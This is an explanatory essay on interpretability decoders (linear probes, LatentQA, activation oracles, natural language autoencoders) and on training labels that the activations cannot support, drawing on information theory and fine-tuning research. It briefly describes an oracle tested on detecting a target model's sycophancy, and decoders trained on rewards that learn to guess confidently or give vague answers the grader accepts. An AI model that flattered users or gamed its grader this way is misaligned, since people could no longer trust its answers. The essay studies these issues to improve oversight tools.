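# When interpretability training targets cannot be recovered from the representation

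## Decoders that read activations, and where their training labels come from

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. Some of its tools are decoders, which are models trained to turn a language model's internal numbers, called activations, into something a person can read, such as a yes or no, an answer to a question, or a paragraph of description. Each training example pairs an input with the output the decoder should give, called the label or training target. A person can label a photograph of a cat by looking at it, but can't label several thousand numbers that way. The people who build decoders therefore usually take their labels from the text the language model was processing at the time. That text may contain a good deal of information that the activations don't, in which case some labels include things the decoder cannot work out from its input.

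### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token position, called an activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction from Anthropic, describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. The model under study is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed while a decoder trains on its activations.

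These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the tenth token can depend only on tokens one to ten. Attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one, but not necessarily all of it. Pretraining rewarded the target model for predicting the next token, so a detail that doesn't help with that may never reach a given position, or a later layer may overwrite it.

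### Linear probes

A probe is a small decoder, usually linear, for a single label. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from the activation h and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). To train a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the target model over a few thousand film reviews that people have labeled positive or negative, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token of each review, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

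Much of a probe's appeal is that it can do very little reasoning of its own. Anthropic's post on activation oracles argues that such lightweight methods are more likely to extract a meaning only when it is already in the activation. However, every property needs its own probe, and someone has to think of the property first.

### LatentQA and activation oracles

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first posted in December 2024) replaced the probe with a language model. The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. They patch activations from layer 15 of the target (Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments) into layer 0 of the copy, add a question in ordinary English, and fine-tune the copy to output the right answer.

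Most prompts produce no behaviour worth asking about, so Pan and colleagues put a "control" prompt, such as an instruction to be a pirate, in front of a "stimulus" prompt, such as a question about the colour of the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview model generated the controls, expanded each into a dialogue and wrote the question-answer pairs. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, both the control prompt and the answer therefore come from a proprietary language model. The dataset has 16,732 items, of which 8,703 are about facts placed in the context, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

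A decoder that receives the activations over the control prompt can take a shortcut by reading the word "pirate" directly from them. So for part of the data, Pan and colleagues withhold those activations and supply only the ones over the stimulus. They concede that this "may appear to make the task infeasible", but reply that the stimulus activations still retain information about the control through attention. That is surely true of some of the information, but whether they retain what is needed for a given answer depends on the answer.

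An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer natural-language questions about activations, and the term comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, who wanted one decoder for arbitrary questions. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At placeholder i, the oracle's own layer-1 activation hᵢ becomes

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖,

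where vᵢ is the activation from the target model. In words: keep what was there, and add the target's activation, rescaled to the same length. (Overwriting hᵢ at that layer, as LatentQA does at layer 0, made activation norms grow 100,000-fold during training.)

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples. About 600,000 are context prediction, in which the oracle predicts the tokens just before or just after one activation or several consecutive ones. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, 48,000 from each of seven existing datasets covering subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 come from LatentQA, and half of those give the oracle the activations of only one to three tokens. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the same mix for a newer target model, Qwen3.6-27B. The training does not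 teach the oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained without labels. The verbalizer takes one activation h and writes a description z; the reconstructor takes only z and outputs an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The usual score is the fraction of variance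 explained (FVE), which is 0 for always predicting the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

Training still uses labels at the start, though. A verbalizer that begins as a plain copy of the target model has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut text snippets off at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, and fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce that summary from the activation at the snippet's last token. They call this a warm start. They also asked Opus for the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and for what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

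The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries keep some influence throughout. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning penalizes the verbalizer for moving away from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. The penalty is meant to keep the descriptions readable, but it also keeps the verbalizer close to the habits it learned from text it never had as input.

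### What the labeller had and the decoder lacks

| Training target | Who or what supplies it | What the supplier had | What the decoder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of the source text | People, or the compilers of a dataset | The whole text, sometimes facts about the world | One activation or a short run of them |
| An answer about a system prompt | o1-preview | The prompt and the dialogue | Often only activations from the user's message |
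| Nearby tokens | The text itself | Every word | One activation or a run of them |
| A summary | Claude Opus 4.5 | All the text up to the chosen token | One activation |
| Later behaviour | The target model's output, or a model with access to it | What the target model went on to do | Activations from before it did so |

In every row, the supplier produced the label without seeing the activation. For example, an annotator marks as positive a review that ends "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong." The single-activation examples in the oracle's yes/no data use a position one to five tokens before the end, so the activation may come from "was", when the sentence could still have ended with "right". Labels for true and false statements can fail in another way. The compiler of a dataset may have looked up a small town to label a statement about which country it is in. If the target model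 never learned where the town is, using a different token or layer won't make the label recoverable.

In one LatentQA example, the system prompt tells the target model to be a pirate, and the model is about to answer a question about the sky with "It be blue, matey!" Its activations over that question very probably carry something like "pirate". Asked what the model's goal is, o1-preview wrote "To sail the Seven Seas." There is less reason to think the activations carry that detail, because o1-preview could as well have written that the goal was to find buried treasure. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think that the answers in LatentQA are often not easily retrievable from activations, and that the data may therefore reward guessing.

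When a decoder is trained to predict nearby tokens, the text itself supplies the labels. If the activation comes from the last word of "her locker combination is", the label is a string of digits that the target model has not yet processed. Predicting earlier tokens is easier because the model has already processed them, but the label is their exact wording, and the activation may hold only the gist. The decoder may have to recover up to 20 tokens according to the main text of Karvonen and colleagues, or up to 50 according to their appendix.

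Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print one of their warm-start summaries, written by Opus. The snippet it summarizes is about a purge at the Korean court and breaks off partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". The summary mentions the arrests of November 15, 1519, quotes two section headers, and notes that the full title of the Annals appeared twice earlier. To continue the snippet, the target model has to predict "eon" and little else. The verbalizer receives only the activation at "Jos", but its training target includes the date. The activation may encode the date, but the procedure doesn't check whether it does.

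Labels from later behaviour at least concern the target model itself. Bauer and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.6 the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Sonnet splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that activations from the first part could plausibly answer. But Sonnet judges what is plausible from the text, and it has already read the second part. If the target model goes on to write "let me try n = 7", the earlier activations may have determined the probability of a 7, but they cannot have determined that 7 would be picked, because language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, take labels from experiments instead. In one, they run the target model on "Paris is the capital of", swap in activations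 from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the output changes and to what. These labels are true because they are measurements of what the model did. Even so, the vector they swap in could encode Rome perfectly without determining what the later layers will do with it.

More supervision from the text doesn't close this gap. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) considered adding this supervision to keep unsupported claims out of NLA descriptions, but observed that it would bias the descriptions away from what activations alone can yield.

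### How much an input can tell

Information theory makes "the activation doesn't carry it" precise, with four ideas.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a label Y before we see any evidence: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

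Most of these decoders are trained with cross-entropy loss. The decoder gives each possible label y a probability q(y), and the loss is −log₂ q(y) for the correct label. (Software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) On a fair die, a decoder that gives each face 1/6 has a loss of 2.58 bits per roll. One that gives the six 1/2 and every other face 1/10 has a loss of 1 bit when a six comes up and 3.32 bits otherwise, or 2.93 on average. The lowest possible average loss equals the entropy, and a decoder reaches it only by giving the true probabilities. For a text answer, the loss is summed over the tokens.

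The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the amount by which knowing an input X reduces uncertainty about Y, where H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. If a friend truthfully reports that the die shows an even number, three faces remain possible. Uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the report carries 1 bit about the roll. If a decoder predicts Y from an activation h, its average cross-entropy loss cannot fall below H(Y|h), no matter how large the decoder is or how long it trains.

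By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on Y only through X, then I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X). Processing X therefore can't add information about Y. If the friend writes "even" on a card, a stranger who has only the card can't get more than 1 bit about the roll, however long they study it. *MaxIM* (2026), on training models to write running summaries, applies the inequality to text. A summary must carry at least as much information about the history it summarizes as it provides about an outcome it helps predict. For a decoder, the activation is the card. The decoder may have general knowledge about pirates or Korean history that helps it interpret the activation, but this knowledge adds no information about the particular case. An oracle also takes a question as input, and the question's wording can reveal part of the answer.

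Information in this sense includes anything a reader could infer from the activation, even conclusions the target model never drew. Anthropic's post on oracles describes a hypothetical target model that represents several facts about a user but never combines them to guess that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on user demographics might combine those facts itself. Similarly, in text inversion, a decoder reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text. In both cases, the answer can be correct but reveal little about the target model's own state.

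### Absent, inaccessible, not reported

When a decoder fails to predict a label, the activation may lack the necessary information. Suppose a story runs "she tossed the coin and it came up", the activation comes from "up", and the label is the result of the toss. If the story gives no hint of the result, the uncertainty about the label given the activation, H(Y|h), is still the full 1 bit, and every decoder will be wrong half the time. This 50% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor could reach from that input. Often the information is only partly missing, as with the pirate who may or may not want to sail the Seven Seas.

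The information may instead be inaccessible, meaning that it is present in a form this kind of decoder can't use. Suppose an activation records the answers of two witnesses along two separate directions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the label is whether they agree. All four combinations are equally common. No straight line separates the cases of agreement from the cases of disagreement, so a linear probe trained on cross-entropy ends with both weights at zero and assigns every case a probability of one half. A decoder that can multiply the two numbers is always right. Inaccessibility therefore depends on the family of decoders, and V-information measures what a chosen family can extract. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect NLAs to recover some information that linear probes miss. They also suspect that some information may be hard to put into words at all, which would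 limit an NLA but not a probe.

Information can also be usable but not reported, meaning that the trained decoder fails to state it. Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on whether a target model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). It was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The oracle had extracted the signal, but its answers hid it because it tends to say "No" whatever the question. When Bauer and colleagues compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" internally, a randomly chosen sycophantic case outranked a randomly chosen honest one 83% of the time.

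Over all of reinforcement learning, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only suggest possible explanations: the information might be missing from the chosen activation, it might be hard to verbalize even for a perfect verbalizer, or the evaluation might be noisy. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the accuracy scores alone.

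## What a decoder learns when the label is missing from its input

When a label contains something the activation lacks, some of the decoder's outputs still score better on average than others, so the decoder learns something from these examples. What it learns depends on the loss. NLA training combines three common losses: cross-entropy in the warm start, squared error for the reconstructor, and a reward for the verbalizer.

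### Cross-entropy: the spread of possible labels

Take all the examples in which the decoder receives the same activation h, or activations it can't tell apart. Their labels may differ. Let p(y|h) be the share of them with label y, and q(y|h) the probability the decoder gives to y. The average loss over these examples is

−Σ p(y|h) log₂ q(y|h) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the labels given this activation, and does not depend on the decoder. KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best decoder outputs p, the true share of each label. If h carries no information about the label, those shares are the base rates. For example, on a yes/no question whose answer is "no" 70% of the time, the best decoder would then give "no" a probability of 0.7 every time.

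The relevant base rates are those among examples that look alike to the decoder, which can differ from the base rates in the whole dataset. For the same reason, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) defines the "blind guess" over only the examples a model can't otherwise answer.

Ordinary language models fall back on base rates in a similar way. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in a model's final layer that encodes how common each token is in the training text, and measured how strongly each prediction relies on it. The model relies on it less for a prompt that starts "In the Louvre, we can find the" than for one that starts "In this world, we can find the". When they spliced two unrelated articles together, the reliance jumped at the join, then fell as the model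 processed more of the second article. It stayed high throughout shuffled text. A decoder fine-tuned from a language model presumably starts with this tendency.

For a text label, the best decoder gives the right probabilities for each token, given the activation and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the right probability for any complete text, given the activation.

Real models can come close to this. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tests this for free text by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense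 exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, shifting probability away from its top answer lowers the loss by about 0.03 bits per question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument with a single scaling factor.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. In one model family, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy was also better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between answers. These results are encouraging for decoders trained with cross-entropy, but the argument for calibration applies only to inputs like the training data.

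### An example with four labels

Suppose a system prompt gives the target model one of four personas, each equally often: pirate, butler, poet or robot. A decoder has to name the persona from the activation at one token in the user's message. In 60% of conversations, the activation reveals the persona. In the other 40%, attention has copied nothing about the persona to that token. We call these activations blank and assume the decoder can recognize them.

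Without the activation, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On a revealing activation, the best decoder gives the right persona a probability of 1 and has no loss. On a blank one, it gives each persona 1/4 and has a loss of 2 bits. The average is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits,

so the activation supplies 1.2 of the 2 bits. Any answer to a blank activation is wrong three times in four, so the lowest error rate is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. A larger decoder can't improve on either number.

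The lowest possible loss depends on whether the decoder can recognize the blanks. Suppose instead that every activation points to some persona: the right one in 60% of conversations, and one picked at random from the four in the rest. The persona it points to is then right 70% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The lowest error rate is still 0.30, but the lowest loss rises to 1.36 bits, because the decoder can never justify more than 70% confidence in any persona. Two decoders can therefore have the same accuracy even though only one has confidence levels that show which answers to trust.

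Recognizable blanks can also have skewed labels. The butler persona, for example, might leave less of a trace because a butler talks much like an ordinary assistant. If 70% of blank activations come from butler conversations and 10% from each of the other three personas, the best decoder under cross-entropy gives the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on every blank.

One can turn these probabilities into an answer by choosing the most likely label or by sampling. Always answering "butler" is wrong on 30% of the blanks. A sampled answer matches the label with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so sampling is wrong on 48%. In general, the most likely answer is wrong with probability 1 − max p and a sampled one with probability 1 − Σp². Sampling never has the lower error rate, and at most it doubles the error. (With four equally likely labels, both methods are wrong 75% of the time.) However,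 sampling preserves the mix of labels. It answers "pirate" on one blank in ten, which is the true share, whereas a decoder that always gives the most likely answer never answers "pirate" on the blanks.

### Squared error: the average

Squared error applies when the output is a number or a vector. If μ is the average label given h, then for any output u,

average of ‖y − u‖² = average of ‖y − μ‖² + ‖μ − u‖².

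Only the last term depends on u, and it is zero when u = μ. The best output is therefore the conditional mean, which becomes the overall mean when the input carries no information. That is why FVE is defined to be zero for a decoder that always predicts the mean activation.

The mean can be a value that never occurs. If a user is equally likely to be 20 or 60 years old, the best prediction is the mean, 40, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell that it is a compromise.

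True information in a description does not always lower squared error. Lek and colleagues show this for NLAs, which scale every activation to length 1. The lowest average loss for a given description is then 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of the activations that could have led to it. Suppose four activations are equally likely and point north, south, east and west. A description that narrows them down to east or west supplies 1 bit of information, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss is 2 with or without the description. A verbalizer rewarded for low squared error therefore gets no extra reward for including this information.

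### Reward: whichever answer pays best

If r(a) is the average reward for answer a over the labels that are possible given h, a decoder that chooses a with probability q(a) gets an average reward of Σ q(a) r(a). It maximizes this average by putting all the probability on the answer with the highest r(a). With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best strategy is to answer "butler" on every blank. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this kind of grading, "I don't know" never scores better on average than the best guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A different scoring rule, such as one with a large enough penalty for mistakes, can make abstaining the best choice.

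Training may also penalize the decoder for moving away from its starting probabilities q₀, as it does for NLAs. If the penalty has strength β, the best distribution is proportional to q₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β), which is a sharpened version of the starting one. For example, suppose the decoder starts at (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on the skewed blanks, a correct answer earns 1 point, and β = 0.2. The probability of "butler" then rises from 70% to 98%, although the activation is no more informative than before.

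This kind of sharpening appears in language models. In a quick test, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. It attributes this to predictions collapsing towards the behaviours that earn the most reward. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the problem. More intensive training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

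In an NLA, a false detail can also earn reward if it helps the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a description that wrongly claims a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king. The king's name may still steer the reconstructor towards activations about that dynasty.

### Why each sample sounds certain

A decoder's calibration shows only across many samples, but a user usually reads one. Consider again the snippet about a purge at the Korean court. The Joseon dynasty had four famous purges of scholars, in 1498, 1504, 1519 and 1545. Suppose the activation encodes that the text is about one of them, but not which. The training summaries come from a model that could read the text, so they state the year without hedging. The decoder that minimizes cross-entropy copies that style. It writes "the purge of", assigns each of the four years its correct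 probability given the activation, and samples one. The user can't tell from that output whether the year came from the activation or from a random draw.

The rest of the description then has to fit the sampled year. In the training summaries, 1519 goes with King Jungjong and 1545 with King Myeongjong. If the decoder samples 1545 when the text was about 1519, the best continuation names Myeongjong, so one wrong sample produces two false details that seem to confirm each other. An optimal decoder would do the same, because a description that paired 1545 with Jungjong would be even less likely.

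Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues analyze the same problem with a simple game in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that leave out what the expert knew, so it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened a box, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. But if the model picks the box itself, by sampling, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half, because it treats its own random choice as evidence from an expert.

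In a decoder's training data, the labeller is the expert. Every earlier word in a label came from someone or something that had the text, so it was good evidence about the next word. When the decoder writes its own description, the earlier words may be random draws, but it still treats them as evidence. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize was, so the prediction returns to one half. Ordinary training on finished labels doesn't teach a decoder to distinguish its own words from the labeller's.

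Language models can be strongly drawn to stay consistent with what they have already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions too hard to answer in one step. Both models nearly always committed to "Yes" or "No" in the first token, then justified wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it rejected 13 as a factor. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognized 87% of such false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT 67%. These models could often have found the right answer by working through the steps. A decoder with a blank activation can't find the answer that way, so checking its claims one at a time would help less.

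A few tokens can account for much of the uncertainty in a text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled language models' answers from individual tokens and found many "forking tokens", where a different choice leads to a very different outcome. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning, where the spread of final answers stays stable over long stretches, then changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token. In the purge description, the year is such a token. If the description is 40 tokens long and the other 39 are nearly certain, the year's 2 bits of loss average out to about 2/40 = 0.05 bits per token. The loss per token can therefore be low even if the year, the one fact the reader wanted, is a pure guess.

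Repeated sampling can reveal guessing that a single answer would hide, because the guesses often differ. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

### The same answer everywhere, and answers too vague to be wrong

Always taking the most likely token removes the randomness, but the output still contains details the activation doesn't support, and they are the same every time. *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result. The oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the target model's activations, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. The oracle seems to have fallen back on common answers, although the post cautions that the right number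 might have ranked high among its alternatives.

If a decoder gives the same answer for every input, running it on twenty unrelated activations will reveal the problem. Sampled guesses are harder to detect because they vary from one activation to the next, as real readings would. Varied, specific output is therefore weak evidence that a decoder is extracting anything specific.

A decoder can also give a vague answer. In the same post, a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers about reasoning transcripts to be vague or generic. Cross-entropy training teaches a decoder to be vague only as often as the labels are, so if a fifth of the labels for blank activations are vague, a fifth of the samples should be too. Training on a reward encourages vague answers when the grader accepts them as correct, since "the text concerns history" is more likely to be right than any specific year.

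Vague wording is sometimes right. If the activation encodes a Joseon purge but not the year, "a purge at the Joseon court" states everything the activation supports, and a reader can still refute it by finding that the text is about something else. "The model is processing a narrative with some tension" fits so many texts that a decoder could ignore its input, give this description every time, and still have an error rate close to zero.

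### Memorizing labels that can't be recovered

So far, the optimum has meant the best a decoder can do on average over all possible data. But a real training set is finite, and an activation of several thousand numbers is almost always unique. A large decoder can therefore memorize that a particular vector goes with "1519", even if the vector contains nothing that would help it predict the year of a new text.

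Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, use a formula for the expected training loss that makes this explicit:

training loss = H(y|x) − I(w; y|x) + KL.

x stands for all the training inputs, y for all their labels and w for the trained weights. H(y|x) is the uncertainty about the labels that remains when the inputs are known. I(w; y|x) is the information about these training labels that is stored in the weights, beyond what the inputs provide. KL is the average distance between the true label probabilities and the network's. A decoder that outputs the true probabilities brings KL to zero. It can only push its training loss below H(y|x) by memorizing training labels.

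In the original four-label example, H(y|x) is 0.8 bits per example. With a million examples, the decoder must store 800,000 bits about the blank examples to reach zero training loss, which is not much for a model with billions of weights.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also calculate how memorization affects the error rate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when each label is changed with probability 0.8 to a random wrong digit. A classifier that stores nothing about these changes must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong. If it stores 1 bit per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%. When they trained an ordinary network on such data, its training accuracy soon passed 20%, the most it could have reached without memorizing, and it did poorly on images with correct labels. Dropout and weight decay, two standard defences against overfitting, didn't prevent this.

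Memorized labels don't help with new activations, where the loss can't average less than 0.8 bits. It will probably be higher, because memorizing also trains the decoder to make confident predictions. If it gives 97% to one persona and 1% to each of the others on every new blank, its average loss on blanks is about 5 bits. Its overall loss is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 bits, even if it is perfect on the revealing activations. A decoder that ignored its input and gave every persona 25% would also average 2 bits.

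Memorization therefore shows up as a gap between the training loss and the loss on held-out examples. The gap opens mainly when training repeats examples, because every example is new during the first pass. A gap doesn't prove that the labels are unrecoverable, since a decoder can also memorize recoverable labels if it has too few examples to learn how to infer them. Labels can also be unrecoverable when there is no gap. In the four-label example, the best possible decoder has a loss of 0.8 bits on both the training and held-out sets.

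Even a simple probe's score can mislead when it is measured only on the training data. The LessWrong post compares the oracle with a probe for sycophancy that ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 77% of the time. The post warns that this score may reflect memorization, because it was measured on the probe's training examples.

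## Evidence from fine-tuning language models on answers they do not know

The same problem arises in ordinary question answering, where researchers can control it better. In closed-book tests, a language model answers without consulting any documents. Its fine-tuning data may include facts it never learned, such as that Benedict is in Hubbard County. Neither the question nor the model's weights contain that answer, so the model can lower its loss only by guessing or memorizing. People had suspected for some years that training on such facts teaches models to make things up, but the controlled tests date from 2024. Later experiments confirmed that this training is harmful and found that part of the harm is that the model becomes worse at recalling facts it already knew.

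### Changing the guess by changing the labels

Kang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the blind guess it learned from unfamiliar training examples. If so, changing only the labels of those examples should change how the model later answers unfamiliar questions.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, which has four-option exam questions, and TriviaQA, which has short trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was to the model before fine-tuning, using its loss on the correct letter for MMLU and the number of wrong answers in 12 samples for TriviaQA.

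In one MMLU training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar questions kept this even spread, but half the unfamiliar ones were labelled B and half were labelled C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly spread labels moved towards 25% for each letter, while the other model's predictions moved towards 50% each for B and C, whatever the right answer was.

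On TriviaQA, a model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer instead. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, the model's tendency to give that answer didn't vary with familiarity, so the label has to coincide with something the model can detect.

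With reinforcement learning, the reward scheme determines how the model responds to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining had no penalty, it abstained. Both results match the expected scores on MMLU, where a random choice among four letters earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. If abstaining has no penalty, answering scores better on average only when the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

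Reward models can also make blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones, and if they were all wrong, it gave low scores. When reward models were then used to train another model to write biographies, 53% of the claims in the biographies were true with an overgenerous reward model, compared with 64% with one that scored unfamiliar claims low.

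Kang and colleagues' experiments explain what happens when a question is entirely unfamiliar to the model, but not when it is partly familiar. Partly familiar questions are probably common, as are activations that contain only some of the information in a label.

### Unknown facts are slow to learn and harmful once learned

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether unknown facts also hurt answers to questions the model could have got right. They first had to find out what the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They sorted the facts into four categories:

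| Category | Rule | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten most likely answers are right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some of the ten are right | 23% |
| Weakly known | None of the ten is right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

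The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples were harmless, since removing them left test accuracy almost unchanged. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, and its test accuracy was lower the more unknown facts it had learned. A straight line fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

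accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, as fractions of the training set. If the model learns unknown facts amounting to another tenth of the training set, its test accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The damage was largest when all the training facts were unknown. In that case, accuracy on highly known test questions was 96% at the early peak and 56% after 50 passes.

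Learning unknown answers to questions like "Where is this place?" also made the model worse at other kinds of question, such as "Who founded this company?", although the slope was shallower, at −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was learning to answer without relying on what it knew.

With half the training facts unknown to the model, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When Gekhman and colleagues changed the unknown labels to "I don't know", the model answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but its accuracy on those was 61.8% at both points. They also found that a model trained only on maybe-known facts scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained only on highly known facts, so a filter that removes everything doubtful would remove some useful examples. All of these results come from a single model and short answers.

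### Old facts get worse as the model learns new ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, so they could observe the whole process. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each attribute value was. Their loss then stayed for a while at the entropy of those values, so they reached the blind guess before they learned facts about particular people. Early in training, the models also attended less to the person's name than to the words that show which attribute comes next.

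Once the models began to learn about individuals, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. Their loss on 16,000 such people rose above the entropy level, so the blind guess would have had a lower loss. Kang and colleagues, in contrast, found that models moved towards the blind guess on unfamiliar questions. The results probably differ because Zucchet and colleagues' models could eventually learn every person in the training data, so late in training nothing rewarded them for using base rates when a name was unfamiliar.

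Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies helped only partly. Fine-tuning on people who had rarely appeared before did not cause this collapse.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar loss in an existing model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed stable in a run without unknown facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at 85–86%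 when trained with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

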